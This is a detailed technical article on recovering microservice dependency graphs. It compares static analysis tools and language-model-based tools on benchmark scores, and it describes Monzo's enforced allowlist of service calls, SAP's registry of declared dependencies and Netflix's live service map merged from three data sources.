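The tool then has to work out the address. The code may set a variable called "host" to "payments" and, a few lines later, join it to the text "/charge". The tool replaces the variable with its value and gets "payments/charge".

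Finally, the tool has to match the address to a service. Deployment files, such as those for Docker Compose, list the programs to start and their network names. If one of those names is "payments", the tool draws an arrow from Checkout to Payments.

*A Feature Dataset of Microservices-based Systems* (2024) describes a tool that resolves addresses in this way, but only within a single Java class. If another class sets the value of "host", the tool may identify the wrong service.

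A more thorough tool could look in the other class, but some addresses aren't written out anywhere in the code. Suppose the shop runs a separate copy of Accounts for each country, and Catalogue builds the address from the word "accounts" and the customer's country code, so the full address doesn't exist until a customer arrives. The tool can report an unknown destination, guess, or leave out the call. *Static analysis tools in the era of cloud-native systems* (2022) reports that, in its tests, the prototype missed connections only at endpoints with several possible addresses, because it expected one address per endpoint.

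Queues cause a different problem. If Checkout puts refund requests in a queue for Payments to collect, each service's code names the queue but not the other service. A tool that looks only for web addresses misses this dependency. To detect it, a tool would have to recognise both uses of the queue and match them. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) presents a static tool but leaves such calls to future work.

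A tool that reads only one programming language can miss all the outgoing calls of a service written in another. If the team rewrites Payments in Go, a Java-only tool can still find Checkout's call to Payments, but not the call from Payments to Accounts. Manglaras and colleagues point out that earlier tools for drawing dependency graphs entirely from code worked only with Java and Spring.

The same team addresses this in *ModARO* (Manglaras, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) with a collection of small, reusable programs that each read one technology. Each service's code repository produces its own partial description. Checkout's description might record a call to "whichever service has the name payments", and the tool looks for that service only after merging all the descriptions. If somebody has renamed Payments, the search fails, which can alert developers to a mistake.

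Manglaras and colleagues tried this on ten open-source projects with 5 to 41 services, and their method could handle every kind of file they encountered. But they wrote 71 of the small programs for the purpose, compared the output with each project's documentation and tried to fix any differences. This shows that a programmer who knows the answer can usually get a tool to produce it. The study didn't test how well the tool would do on an unfamiliar system, or whether the documentation was correct.

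### A test with a known answer

*Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2024) reports how many errors existing tools made on the same applications. The researchers searched academic databases, Google, Reddit, Medium and X, and found 13 tools, all but one of them open source.

The study compared nine of thirteen tools. Two of the other four relied on tools already on the list, and one would not compile. The last handles only remote procedure calls (RPCs), whereas the test applications all use REST, a common way of sending requests to web addresses. Its exclusion limits what we can conclude from the study about companies such as Google, whose services communicate mainly through RPCs.

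The tools were tested on 17 open-source applications written in Java, mostly with Spring. The ground truth was a diagram of each application that researchers had already drawn by hand. The applications have 5 to 17 components, which include databases and outside systems as well as services, and 6 to 42 connections. The averages are 11 components and 22 connections, according to the plan that Schneider, Soldani and colleagues (2024) published before the study, under the same title as the study.

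Two researchers independently compared each tool's output with the diagrams. These were the results for connections:

| Tool | Real connections | Found | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 385 | 320 | 27 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MicroDepGraph | 245 | 124 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 324 | 279 | 432 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| RAD-source | 385 | 7 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
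| Prophet | 385 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| RAD | 259 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| ContextMap | 206 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| MicroGraal | 173 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

(The recalls above for Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator are calculated from the counts in the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the two.) The ninth tool, microMiner, must run the system to find connections, so the researchers tested only how well it detects components.

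F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is. Attack Graph Generator's precision and recall average 0.63, but its F1 is 0.54. F1 also equals 2 × found / (2 × found + false + missed), so the shop's diagram, with four correct arrows, one false and two missing, scores 8/11, or 0.73.

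F1 gives a false connection the same weight as a missing one, although missing ones usually do more harm in an outage. MicroDepGraph, for example, has a higher F1 than Attack Graph Generator but missed nearly half of the connections it could have found.

The number of real connections varies because not every tool could analyse every application, and each tool's published recall figure excludes the applications it could not analyse. When all 385 connections are counted, recall falls to 0.72 for Attack Graph Generator and 0.32 for MicroDepGraph, while Code2DFD stays at 0.83.

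### Why most of the tools found almost nothing

RAD, ContextMap and MicroGraal found no connections, and Prophet and RAD-source together found 11. All five appeared to run successfully. Schneider and colleagues reproduced MicroGraal's published result on Train Ticket, a well-known demonstration system, but the tool returned nothing for any application in the test set. RAD likewise found connections in the application its developers had used but none in the others.

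The researchers' plan had noted that developers often evaluate such tools on fewer than five applications. These failures suggest that good results from such a small test may depend on how those applications were written. An operator would notice an empty graph, but couldn't tell by looking at a graph with 83% of the connections, like Code2DFD's, that any were missing.

The tools that worked best started with deployment files. Attack Graph Generator used only these files, and most of the connections it reported were false. The paper doesn't explain each error, but a likely cause is that a deployment file can show which programs are able to reach each other without showing which ones actually do. The deployment files also omitted 65 of the 182 components in the test set.

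Code2DFD also searches the source code for keywords that indicate particular kinds of component and connection. It found 178 of the 182 components, so its main weakness was in finding the connections between them. It found only 86 of the 160 endpoints.

Two of the study's authors, Schneider and Scandariato, built Code2DFD, and some of the team helped create the test set. The team had their method reviewed before the study began and released their data, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. But a tool whose developers know this kind of application well may do better on it than on other kinds.

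Schneider and colleagues think existing techniques could achieve nearly perfect scores, because none of the missed items seemed impossible to detect. They blame most false reports on rough rules of thumb and programming mistakes. Prophet, for example, treats every top-level folder as a service. Their optimism is reasonable for applications like those tested, which have similar designs and leave out some harder cases, such as services written in several languages.

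### Two ways of combining tools

Researchers can combine tools by accepting a connection if any of them reports it, or only if all of them do. The choice determines which kind of error remains. For Code2DFD and Attack Graph Generator, the results were:

| Rule | Found, of 385 | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either tool reports it | 373 | 412 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Both tools report it | 279 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

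(If only one of the tools could analyse an application, the researchers used that tool's results under either rule.)

An operator could use the longer list to look for possible effects of an outage, and the shorter one where a false connection would cause serious problems.

The best combination used four tools and reached an F1 of 0.91 for components, connections and endpoints together, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.89. It took components from Code2DFD, connections from Code2DFD and MicroDepGraph, and endpoints from Code2DFD, RAD and RAD-source. For connections alone, the best F1 was 0.89, only slightly above Code2DFD's 0.87. The researchers chose the combination after seeing how each tool scored on these 17 applications, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

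### What language models have added

Newer tools use language models, but they recover different things, so their scores are not comparable with Code2DFD's. *ArchAgent* (Pan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a diagram of a large program's main parts. Static analysis first records which files, classes and functions refer to one another. A language model then summarises each file, and the tool divides the summaries into overlapping groups small enough for the model to process. The model writes an overview that follows the code from its entry points, and the tool merges several partial diagrams into one.

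Pan and colleagues tested ArchAgent on eight large open-source projects. Thirty engineers compared its diagrams with the projects' published ones, marked each box and line as true or false, and added anything missing. ArchAgent's average F1 was 0.966, compared with 0.860 for DeepWiki, a popular tool for generating documentation.

These scores measure agreement with the diagrams that developers chose to publish, which may leave out many individual calls. ArchAgent also takes documentation as input, and the paper mentions no step to remove the reference documents, so its input may have included the answers. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were invented links.

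In a second experiment, each engineer chose a repository they had worked on. Giving ArchAgent a dependency graph, showing what the code depended on and what depended on it, raised the weighted F1 score of its diagrams by 0.11 with one model and 0.07 with another.

*Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SemRef, a system that uses a language model to correct the output of older tools that sort a program's files into modules. SemRef prompts the model to choose which modules to split or merge and which files to move. To guard against reasons the model has made up, it compares many of the proposed moves with the dependencies in the code and prompts the model again if the two conflict.

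SemRef improved all 90 results it was applied to, which came from ten tools on nine projects. Depending on the measure, it closed between 18% and 43% of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Three of the four other models tested did better on most measures, so newer ones may improve the results further. But SemRef only groups files within a program and doesn't look for calls between services.

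Research on robot software comes closer to that problem. Software built with ROS 2, a common robotics framework, consists of separate programs called nodes that send one another messages. Launch files determine which nodes start and what names they use. In *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems* (Benchat, Briechle and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code analysis lists the nodes, and a language model infers how they fit together. The researchers restrict the model to the kinds of element that ROS 2 allows, and anything it invents lowers its precision score.

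On a small artificial system, the diagrams of the whole system had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75. On part of Autoware, a system for self-driving vehicles, they had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.35, meaning they contained no made-up elements but omitted about two thirds of the real ones. The model's diagrams of individual Autoware nodes did contain made-up elements, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.55. Benchat and colleagues attribute the drop partly to helper classes that hide the standard commands for sending messages, which can cause ordinary static tools to fail too.

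In a follow-up, *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues, 2026), the system listed the nodes and launch files before drawing the whole architecture. The paper reports a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95 on a robot that takes apart brick constructions. The improvement is hard to interpret because this robot has about 1,500 lines of code and a single launch file. It has no nested launch files or prefixes that rename nodes, both of which made recovery difficult in the earlier study.

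Language models are much better at reading a graph that somebody else has recovered. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) gave nine models the graphs of three robot systems and checked their answers against records of the running systems. Only 300 of 11,070 answers were wrong, but 297 of those errors were about whether two nodes exchanged messages, the kind of question an engineer would ask during an outage. Most of the errors involved the largest system, which had just 40 nodes.

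Designing a new system from a written description is a separate task, though researchers score it similarly. Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to design two small applications. Its F1 for communication between services was 0.61 without examples, when it proposed too many links, and 0.82 with examples. An extra link in such a design may be a poor choice, but it isn't an error about existing software.

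### No ground truth for thousands of services

Schneider and colleagues call their test set the largest of its kind, and its biggest application has 42 connections. No company appears to have published a verified list of dependencies for a system of thousands of services. The published graphs of large systems, such as Meta's with 18,500 services, come from logs or traces and would themselves need to be verified.

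Making such a list by hand would be slow. Zhang and colleagues note that an expert may need hundreds of hours to recover the architecture of a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and they found only nine projects with a published ground truth. At a company that replaces services as quickly as Uber does, part of the list would be out of date before anyone finished it.

Scores from small applications may not carry over to large systems, even if the tool's error rates stay the same. The 17 applications have about 1,600 pairs of components with no real connection, counting each direction separately. Code2DFD wrongly reported 27 of these pairs (1.7%) as connected. A company with 2,000 services that each call ten others would have 20,000 real dependencies and nearly four million unconnected pairs. At the same error rates, Code2DFD would find 16,600 of the real dependencies but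 also report about 67,000 false ones, and its precision would fall from 0.92 to about 0.20.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. If false reports come mainly from mistakes in reading individual calls, they would increase with the number of calls, and precision could stay near 0.92. If the tool instead connected programs merely because they shared a network, false reports would increase with the number of pairs of programs. The test set can't show which pattern would hold in large systems, because all its applications are small.

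The effect of size on recall is also uncertain. A large company may use several languages and many ways of sending requests, which would make static recovery harder, but it may also enforce one way of making calls, which would make recovery easier. Monzo's rpcmap, for example, reads only the bank's own code. Uber's code-reading tool shows that static analysis can be useful in a company with thousands of services, but nobody knows how many unsafe dependencies it missed.

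An operator without a ground truth can still estimate a tool's recall by comparing its output with another tool's. Almost every connection MicroDepGraph reported was real, so the share of them that Code2DFD also found gives an estimate of Code2DFD's recall. Schneider and colleagues' published counts imply that Code2DFD found 113 of MicroDepGraph's 124 real connections, or 91%. That estimate is too high, because Code2DFD's actual recall was 83%.

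Attack Graph Generator gives a closer estimate. It reported 711 connections, of which 279 were real, and Code2DFD found 226 of those 279, or 81%. But to get that figure, the operator would first have to check all 711 connections and discard the 432 false ones.

The estimate is accurate only if each tool is no more likely to find a connection the other found than one the other missed. Code2DFD and MicroDepGraph both read Docker Compose files and Java code, so they tend to find the same easy connections and miss the same hard ones. Lists of connections from less similar sources, such as source code and network traffic, should give a better estimate.

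## Monzo's enforced list of permitted calls

A company that cannot verify its list of dependencies can configure its network to block any call that is not on the list. The security team at Monzo, an app-based bank, set out to do this in 2019. Monzo had over 1,500 services with more than 9,300 connections between them, and any service could call any other. The team wanted to prevent an intruder who took over a minor service, such as the one that handles pictures for customers' savings pots, from using it to reach a service that moves money.

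Monzo described the method in a post on 6 November 2019. According to its follow-up post, *Controlling outbound traffic from Kubernetes*, the team began without knowing which services called which.

### A trial on the ledger

The team started with one service, the ledger, which holds the authoritative record of customers' balances and all movements of money. The finance department wanted strict control over it and was keen to help.

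To find the ledger's callers, the engineers wrote rpcmap, a static tool that reads all of Monzo's Go code and looks for lines that seem to send a request to another service. They then checked the ledger's list of callers by hand. Jack Kleeman, a backend engineer at Monzo, told InfoQ that they had not relied on integration tests or live traffic because the tests did not cover every path through the code, and a call that is rare in live traffic may still matter, since "a bank can have yearly processes".

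The engineers then gave the approved list to Kubernetes, the software that starts and manages the copies of each service. In Kubernetes, an operator can attach a network policy to a service to specify who may connect to it. This worked for the ledger, but the team saw several problems with doing the same for 1,500 services. They could not test a policy without the risk of blocking real traffic. Many teams did not want to review every new caller, and engineers would have had to edit configuration files they rarely touched.

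The list also belonged to the wrong service. If engineers rolled the ledger back to undo a fault, they might also restore an older list of callers, and the network would block any service approved since then.

### How a rule file becomes a network rule

The final design stores permissions with the caller. Each service's folder contains one small file for every service it calls, named after the called service. In the invented shop, the folder for Payments would contain a file called accounts.rule. The rpcmap tool generates these files and runs again whenever an engineer sends new code to the company's repository. An automated check accepts the code only if the rule files match it, and a person also reviews the files. A team with a critical service can ask to review every rule file named after that service, in any folder, so the finance department still sees each new caller of the ledger.

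When Monzo releases a service, its deployment software turns the rule files into labels on the running instances. For example, each instance of Payments would carry a label meaning "may call Accounts", and the policy for Accounts would accept connections only from instances with that label. The policies differ only in the service's name, and they don't change when a new caller is added. The engineers first considered writing a separate policy for each pair, but more than 9,300 policies would have caused serious performance problems.

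Some services, such as the monitoring services that collect measurements, need to call almost every service on the platform. Listing all of those services by name would require constant editing, so Monzo sorted services into broad types and wrote policies that let certain callers reach every service of a given type.

### What rpcmap missed

The engineers did not trust rpcmap enough to start blocking traffic immediately. They used Calico, the networking software that applies the policies, to add a last rule that logged any traffic the policies did not permit and let it through. A badly wrong policy could have flooded the logs, so they also wrote a program that only counted these packets, and they turned on full logging once the counts were low. Kleeman's slides for a 2020 conference talk, *Network Isolation for 1500 Microservices*, give an example in which about 49 million packets belonged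 to connections that were already open. Another 10,243 were checked against the policies, and none failed.

Monzo first applied the policies in its test environment, which runs the same platform as production. Real calls soon showed up as forbidden traffic because rpcmap had not found them in the code. The engineers generally fixed this by adding a comment naming the called service, which rpcmap treats as a call. For the few services not written in Go, they wrote the rules by hand. Within a couple of days they had dealt with all the forbidden traffic and switched the test environment to blocking. From then on, a call without a rule file would fail there before the code reached customers.

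Production then revealed more calls that rpcmap had missed and the test environment had not exercised. The team fixed those too, until the count of forbidden packets fell to zero. Monzo does not report how many calls rpcmap missed or what they had in common, so outsiders cannot calculate the tool's recall. The likely causes include addresses that the code assembles at runtime, which other static tools fail to resolve.

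At the end of the project, a service could call six others on average instead of 1,500. This average matches 9,300 connections divided among 1,500 services, so it probably excludes the catch-all policies. A single monitoring service with permission to call everything would add about 1,500 connections and raise the average by one.

### From alerts to blocking

When the post appeared, Monzo was blocking unlisted calls in its test environment but only raising alerts about them in production. It planned to wait a month before blocking them in production too, in case some rarely used path still lacked a rule. A month of alerts could miss a process that runs once a year, but blocking would break that process only if rpcmap had also missed its call and nobody had run it in the test environment. Both may happen to the same process, since code that runs once a year may be old and unlike the rest.

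Monzo turned the blocking on, though its later posts give no date. The 2020 follow-up post describes the project as finished and explains that Monzo extended the same rule files to outbound internet traffic, where it logs and then drops anything without a rule. The clearest evidence is in Monzo (2022), written when the company had over 2,000 services. According to that post, a new service "cannot talk to other services or access the internet by default" and gets a connection only through an explicit grant.

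By then the deployment software was analysing each service's approved code to find its valid connections. The 2022 post does not mention a separate review of rule files, although another engineer still had to approve every code change. If permissions now follow automatically from the code, the list stays accurate with very little work. But it is also a weaker check, because unless the reviewer notices an unwise new call, the call gets its permission along with the code that makes it.

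Monzo may have changed how it enforces the list since 2019, when the team was planning to move enforcement into a service mesh, a layer of helper programs that carry traffic between services. Monzo's *The Engineering Behind the Platform* reports that the company now has more than 3,000 services and has moved them to a new Kubernetes cluster that Amazon manages. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* reports that automated checks on new code are mandatory, and that an engineer who wants to bypass one has to justify it to several people. Neither account mentions the network rules.

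### Why blocking makes the list complete

Let P be the set of permitted pairs of services and S the set of pairs whose calls succeed. Without enforcement, S may contain pairs that are not in P, and the operator can't tell how many. With enforcement, any call outside P fails, so every pair in S is also in P. The recall of the list, measured against the calls that succeed, is therefore

|S ∩ P| / |S| = 1.

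Monzo raised recall to 1 by blocking the calls it had not found, whereas operators who rely on traces or code analysis try to raise it by finding more of the real calls. The bank therefore calls its information about the ledger provable. An engineer can list the ledger's callers by searching for every rule file with the ledger's name, and Monzo says the result is exhaustive.

In November 2019, most of the production list was complete only for traffic that had already occurred, because the network was not yet blocking unlisted calls. The ledger's policy from the trial may already have been blocking them. The search also misses callers that don't need a rule file because a catch-all policy permits them, so an inspector would have to read those policies too.

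Blocking also makes mistakes more serious, because a missing rule can cause an outage, while a missing arrow on a diagram may mislead an engineer during one. This is why most service owners at Google report unlisted calls in production rather than block them, and why Monzo waited before it started blocking.

Monzo's list is informative because it permits only about 0.4% of the 2.2 million possible pairs, leaving aside the catch-all policies. A list that permitted every pair would also be complete, but it would be useless. Enforcement doesn't guarantee precision, because some permitted calls may never happen. Monzo hasn't published how many of the 9,300 connections carried any traffic.

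The permissions are also coarse. Monzo's 2019 network policies checked which service was connecting, but not which endpoint it was calling. If Catalogue may connect to Accounts to look up a customer's country, the network would also let it call an endpoint that changes the customer's address. By 2022 Monzo had about 6,000 endpoints on its 2,000 services. Monzo's *Humans who can RPC* describes permissions for individual endpoints, but these govern calls that staff make by hand. The security team had previously kept those permissions in a separate list, which became unreliable because engineers forgot to update it when they added endpoints. Monzo moved the permissions into the files that define the endpoints, much as it had put the rule files beside the callers' code.

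### Permitted pairs and forbidden chains

A complete list of permitted pairs can still allow a chain of calls that nobody intended. *CloudCover*, by Brucker-Hahn, Feng and colleagues, gives the example of an ordinary application and a sensitive one that both call the same data service, which reads from an ordinary database and a sensitive one. All four connections are legitimate, but together they give the ordinary application a route to the sensitive database. If an intruder controls that application, only the data service's own checks can block this route. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy because it can end up using its own permissions for a caller that lacks them.

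An intruder could also take over the data service and query the databases when no application has sent a request. Each query would be a permitted call, so the network would let it through.

CloudCover checks whole chains of calls. It first analyses the source code of every service, tracing the address in each request back through the variables that produced it. Where part of an address comes from a user, it substitutes a wildcard. It then uses the results to build a list of permitted chains, such as "sensitive application, data service, sensitive database". While the system runs, each request carries a record of the services that led to it, and a separate program compares this record with the list before the next service receives the request.

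The analysis found every chain that the researchers had identified by hand in example applications. In a test with artificial services, CloudCover handled more than 900 requests per second along chains of five services. Neither result shows how the method would work at a bank with thousands of services, where people would have far more to review. If each of 1,500 services may call six others, there are about 9,000 permitted pairs but up to 1.9 million chains of four calls.

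Chains of calls matter for maintenance as well as security. By 2018 Monzo had too many services to run on a laptop, and its engineers found it hard to determine the smallest set that a given operation needed, according to Monzo's *Redefining our microservice development process*. The list of permitted pairs, introduced a year later, gives only an upper limit on that set. If each service had six callees and none overlapped, chains of up to four calls could reach 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 services, enough to cover every service at the bank. The real reach is smaller because many services share callees, but a trace of the operation would show much more accurately which services it uses.

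### Queues and shared databases

Services can also affect one another without a direct call that a network policy could block. At the time of the project, Monzo used Apache Cassandra as its main database and Apache Kafka for message queues. If Checkout sends refund requests to Payments through Kafka, a rule that lets both services use Kafka doesn't reveal the link between them.

Databases are easier to separate. By 2022, each Monzo service could read only the data and secrets stored under its own name. But two services with separate data on the same database machines can still fail together, as happened at Google Business Profile, and an engineer could not see that risk from the rules about which service may call which.

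### One language and one way to make a call

Monzo's method depended on earlier decisions about how to write services. Patel, one of its engineers, said in InfoQ's *Building a Banking Infrastructure with Microservices* (2020) that 99% of the bank's 1,600 services were in Go. That leaves about 16 in other languages, few enough for someone to write their rules by hand. A generator creates the skeleton of each new service, and shared libraries handle its calls and use of queues. Most calls therefore look alike in the code, which makes them easiest for a tool such as rpcmap to analyze. Even the Python services that run machine-learning models use the same RPC software.

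Monzo keeps all its backend code in one repository, so a single search covers every caller. Its services run on one platform, so the network policies can apply to all of them. Uber uses a mix of languages, so it would have needed several versions of rpcmap.

Keeping the code uniform takes continued effort. Monzo lets teams depart from the standard structure if they justify and document it. By 2026 its engineers could use language models to produce 10 or 20 versions of a change within hours, and the bank had written its conventions into the models' instructions so that new code would match the existing code.

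### SAP's declared dependencies

Unlike Monzo's list, SAP's company-wide registry, which Baltes and colleagues studied, is not enforced. It contains the dependencies that each team declares, and draws on several source systems to record who owns a service, which cloud environment it runs in and whether it is still in development, on general release or due for retirement.

The researchers built a tool that draws hundreds of these services at once. Points repel each other unless a dependency links them, so connected services form clusters and unconnected ones drift to the edge. In one large part of the company, the services split into two clusters, which matched SAP's older and newer cloud environments. A few services from the newer environment appeared near the older cluster, and the researchers found that SAP had already marked them for retirement.

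Other patterns matched the company's organisational structure. One unit's services depended almost entirely on one another, while another unit's relied heavily on services from other units. Baltes and colleagues connect this with Conway's law, which holds that organisations design systems that mirror their own communication structures. They consider such patterns harmless when they reflect each unit's purpose. Most of the incomplete entries that the researchers examined belonged to services that were retired, being phased out or marginal to the platform.

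If a team at SAP forgets to declare a dependency, its service keeps working and nothing prompts anyone to correct the entry. At Monzo, the same omission makes a call fail, usually in the test environment and within days. But SAP could not easily copy Monzo's method, because SAP's services range from small programs to large applications and run in several cloud environments.

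## Netflix's live map, merged from three sources

Netflix's Service Topology combines three kinds of records of what the company's thousands of services do while they run. It doesn't rely on teams to declare their dependencies, as SAP's registry does, or on blocking undeclared calls, as Monzo's network does.

### Four years of the same questions

*From Silos to Service Topology* (Jain, Sukumar and colleagues, 2026), a post on Netflix's engineering blog, describes how engineers went through thousands of support requests from colleagues, sent over four years, before building the map. People repeatedly asked what their service depended on, whether a failure was their own or came from something they called, and whom they would affect by taking a service down for maintenance. Some asked why a service appeared in their metrics as "Unknown". The post gives examples of these requests but doesn't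 count them, so it provides only loose evidence of the need for a map.

According to InfoQ, two Netflix engineers told a conference in March 2026 about an incident that took four hours from the first alert to the resolution. They said that it and three related incidents occupied nine teams and more than 30 engineers.

Netflix had tried to build such a map before, using third-party graph databases, vendor products and in-house prototypes. Some storage systems that could handle thousands of nodes struggled with Netflix's number of services and volume of traffic. Maps that were hours old were useless because teams release new versions several times a day. The engineers also concluded that no single data source could provide the whole graph.

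### Three sources and their blind spots

The broadest source is network traffic, which eBPF programs record inside each machine's operating system. A service appears in these records even if its programmers added no instrumentation. But the records show only that two programs were connected, not which endpoint the caller used.

Metrics fill in some of that detail, but only for calls made by instrumented services. When one of these services calls another, it reports the endpoint, the protocol, how long the call took and whether it failed.

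The third source is request traces, which can show that Catalogue called Accounts while serving a particular customer. Netflix samples them, so its combined traces may miss rarely used paths, as Uber's do.

Each source produces its own graph, and Netflix stores the three separately. Engineers can query one graph or all three together, and the results should arrive in under a second.

### Putting names to network addresses

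Network traffic records contain addresses, so the software has to determine which service was using each address at the time. Netflix's earlier method often got this wrong. sysdesign-wiki's *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025), which summarises a Netflix post and quotes much of it, explains that a tracking service sent out an update each time an address changed, sometimes late.

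Suppose an address is reassigned from Catalogue to Payments at 12:00, but the announcement doesn't arrive until 12:30. If Checkout connects to that address at 12:05, the software records a call to Catalogue instead of Payments. This adds a false dependency to the graph and may leave out a real one. Netflix tried waiting 15 minutes before matching addresses to services, which reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. The wait would be too short in this example, because the announcement arrives 25 minutes after the connection.

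In the current design, each machine names its own end of every connection, since it can look up which program it is running. A record from Payments might show that Payments held the address from 12:04 to 12:06. The collecting machines share these time ranges and use them to name the other end of Checkout's connection. If no range fits, they try again later, and if that fails, they leave the address unnamed. Netflix accepts a small percentage of unnamed connections but no wrong names, so this step trades some recall for precision.

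The engineers tested the new method on Zuul, the gateway that handles all traffic entering Netflix's cloud. They chose it because its routing configuration shows which services it calls, so they could list its dependencies without using the traffic records. About 40% of the dependencies that the traffic records showed for Zuul were wrong under the old method, but the engineers found no errors in two weeks with the new one.

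This was a demanding test of precision because such errors are more common for services with many instances, according to Netflix as quoted by sysdesign-wiki. But the result doesn't measure how many of Zuul's real dependencies were missing from the records. It also predates Netflix's description of the map by a year. sysdesign-wiki is very likely right that these records are the map's network source, though Jain and colleagues don't name the recording software.

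### From network hops to direct arrows

Even with correct names, the records don't directly show which service calls which, because traffic often passes through an intermediary such as a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines. If Checkout calls Payments through a load balancer, the records contain one connection from Checkout to the load balancer and another from the load balancer to Payments.

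Netflix processes the records in three stages, which InfoQ's *How Netflix Scaled Its Real-Time Service Map* describes:

1. Software reads the records from Kafka, the message queue that holds them, discards invalid ones and groups the rest into five-minute batches.
2. It finds the intermediaries and replaces the hops through them with direct arrows from caller to called service.
3. It adds information such as each service's owner and current health, then stores the result in a graph database.

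An earlier version had only two stages, according to thenote.app's *Building Service Topology at Scale*, a summary of Netflix's second post. To replace the hops, the software has to bring all the traffic for one destination together on one machine. Some machines handling popular destinations received up to 100 times the typical traffic, and in that version they also had to look up owners and health. Separating these lookups from the hop replacement let Netflix spread the work out again after the hops had been resolved.

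Replacing hops is simple when everything behind a load balancer belongs to one service, because every caller must then be calling that service. It is harder when several services share an intermediary. Suppose Catalogue and Checkout both connect to a load balancer that forwards traffic to Accounts and Payments. In one five-minute batch, the records show:

| Connection | Number |
|---|---|
| Catalogue → load balancer | 900 |
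| Checkout → load balancer | 100 |
| Load balancer → Accounts | 950 |
| Load balancer → Payments | 50 |

There are four possible direct arrows, two from each caller. Each caller must have reached at least one service, and at least one caller must have reached each service. Seven different graphs satisfy these conditions.

The connection counts narrow this down if each incoming connection leads to exactly one outgoing connection. Payments received only 50 connections, so most of Catalogue's 900 and at least half of Checkout's 100 must have gone to Accounts, which makes those two arrows certain. The 50 connections to Payments could have come from Checkout, from Catalogue or from both, so three graphs remain. In the real shop, Catalogue never calls Payments, so if software drew every possible arrow, one of its four arrows would be false, a precision of 3/4. The uncertainty grows with the number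 of services, since 20 callers and 30 called services behind one gateway have 600 possible arrows.

Real intermediaries can make the numbers less helpful because many keep connections open and send several callers' requests over the same one. Matching by timing might help, but it becomes unreliable in heavy traffic, as TraceWeaver's tests showed.

Netflix's intermediaries include shared ones such as API gateways and proxies, so the problem probably arises there. Jain and colleagues write only that the second stage combines incoming and outgoing traffic to reconstruct the direct paths. They don't explain how Netflix picks a graph when several fit, and neither does InfoQ in its account of the second post.

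### Why the map may fall behind

When the graph database can't keep up, the third stage slows down, then the second and then the first, until the software stops taking new records from Kafka. The records wait there until the software can process them. The map becomes out of date, but Netflix doesn't have to throw records away.

Dropping a record is worse than delaying it. A delayed record still adds its arrow to the map eventually, but a dropped one may have been the only evidence of a rare call, and nothing in the finished map would show that an arrow was missing.

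The delay can be substantial. Netflix's machines produce about five million traffic records a second. Suppose the software can process only four million a second for an hour. At the end of the hour, it will be working on records from minute 48, so the map will be 12 minutes behind. If traffic then falls to three million a second, the software will need another hour to catch up.

Netflix considers this better than a map rebuilt at fixed intervals, which may already be out of date when an incident starts. Still, a surge in traffic could both cause an incident and delay the map. An engineer investigating a dependency that appeared ten minutes ago needs to know how far behind the map is, or the dependency's absence from the map will look like evidence that it doesn't exist.

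### What merging does to precision and recall

When an engineer asks for the combined view, the software returns the union of the three graphs, which contains every arrow that appears in at least one of them:

E(merged) = E(network) ∪ E(metrics) ∪ E(traces).

A union suits these sources because keeping only the arrows that all three graphs share would remove every outgoing arrow from services without instrumentation, along with the arrows on any path that sampling missed.

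In the shop, suppose the team bought Payments from another company and can't add instrumentation to it. Storefront also keeps one connection to Checkout open all day, and the network source records a connection only when it closes. Finally, the load balancer has led to the false arrow from Catalogue to Payments. The three graphs might then look like this:

| Dependency | Real? | Network | Metrics | Traces |
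|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storefront → Catalogue | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Storefront → Checkout | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Checkout → Payments | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checkout → Accounts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Catalogue → Accounts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Payments → Accounts | yes | yes | no | no |
| Catalogue → Payments | no | yes | no | no |

The network and metrics graphs each have a recall of 5/6, and the trace graph has a recall of 4/6. The union contains all six real dependencies and one false one, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 6/7. Keeping only the arrows that appear in all three graphs would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/6.

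The recall of a union can't be lower than that of its best source. If the sources had recalls r₁, r₂ and r₃ and missed dependencies independently, the union's recall would be

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃).

If the three sources had recalls of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and missed dependencies independently, their combined recall would be 0.985. But Netflix's sources don't miss dependencies independently. A service without instrumentation is likely to be missing from both the metrics and the traces, and a call that nobody makes is missing from all three sources, so the true figure would probably be lower.

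False arrows accumulate too, because adding a source to a union can't remove an arrow. In the example, Catalogue's metrics list Accounts as the only service it calls, which is good evidence against the arrow to Payments, but the union keeps the arrow. Netflix preserves each source's own information in the combined view, so an engineer who thinks to check can see that only the network graph contains this arrow and treat it with more suspicion.

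### Do network records make the map complete?

The network records cover services that nobody has instrumented. Jain and colleagues write that these records "ensure completeness — we don't miss anything", which is reasonable as a comparison with traces and metrics but overstates how completely the records capture dependencies.

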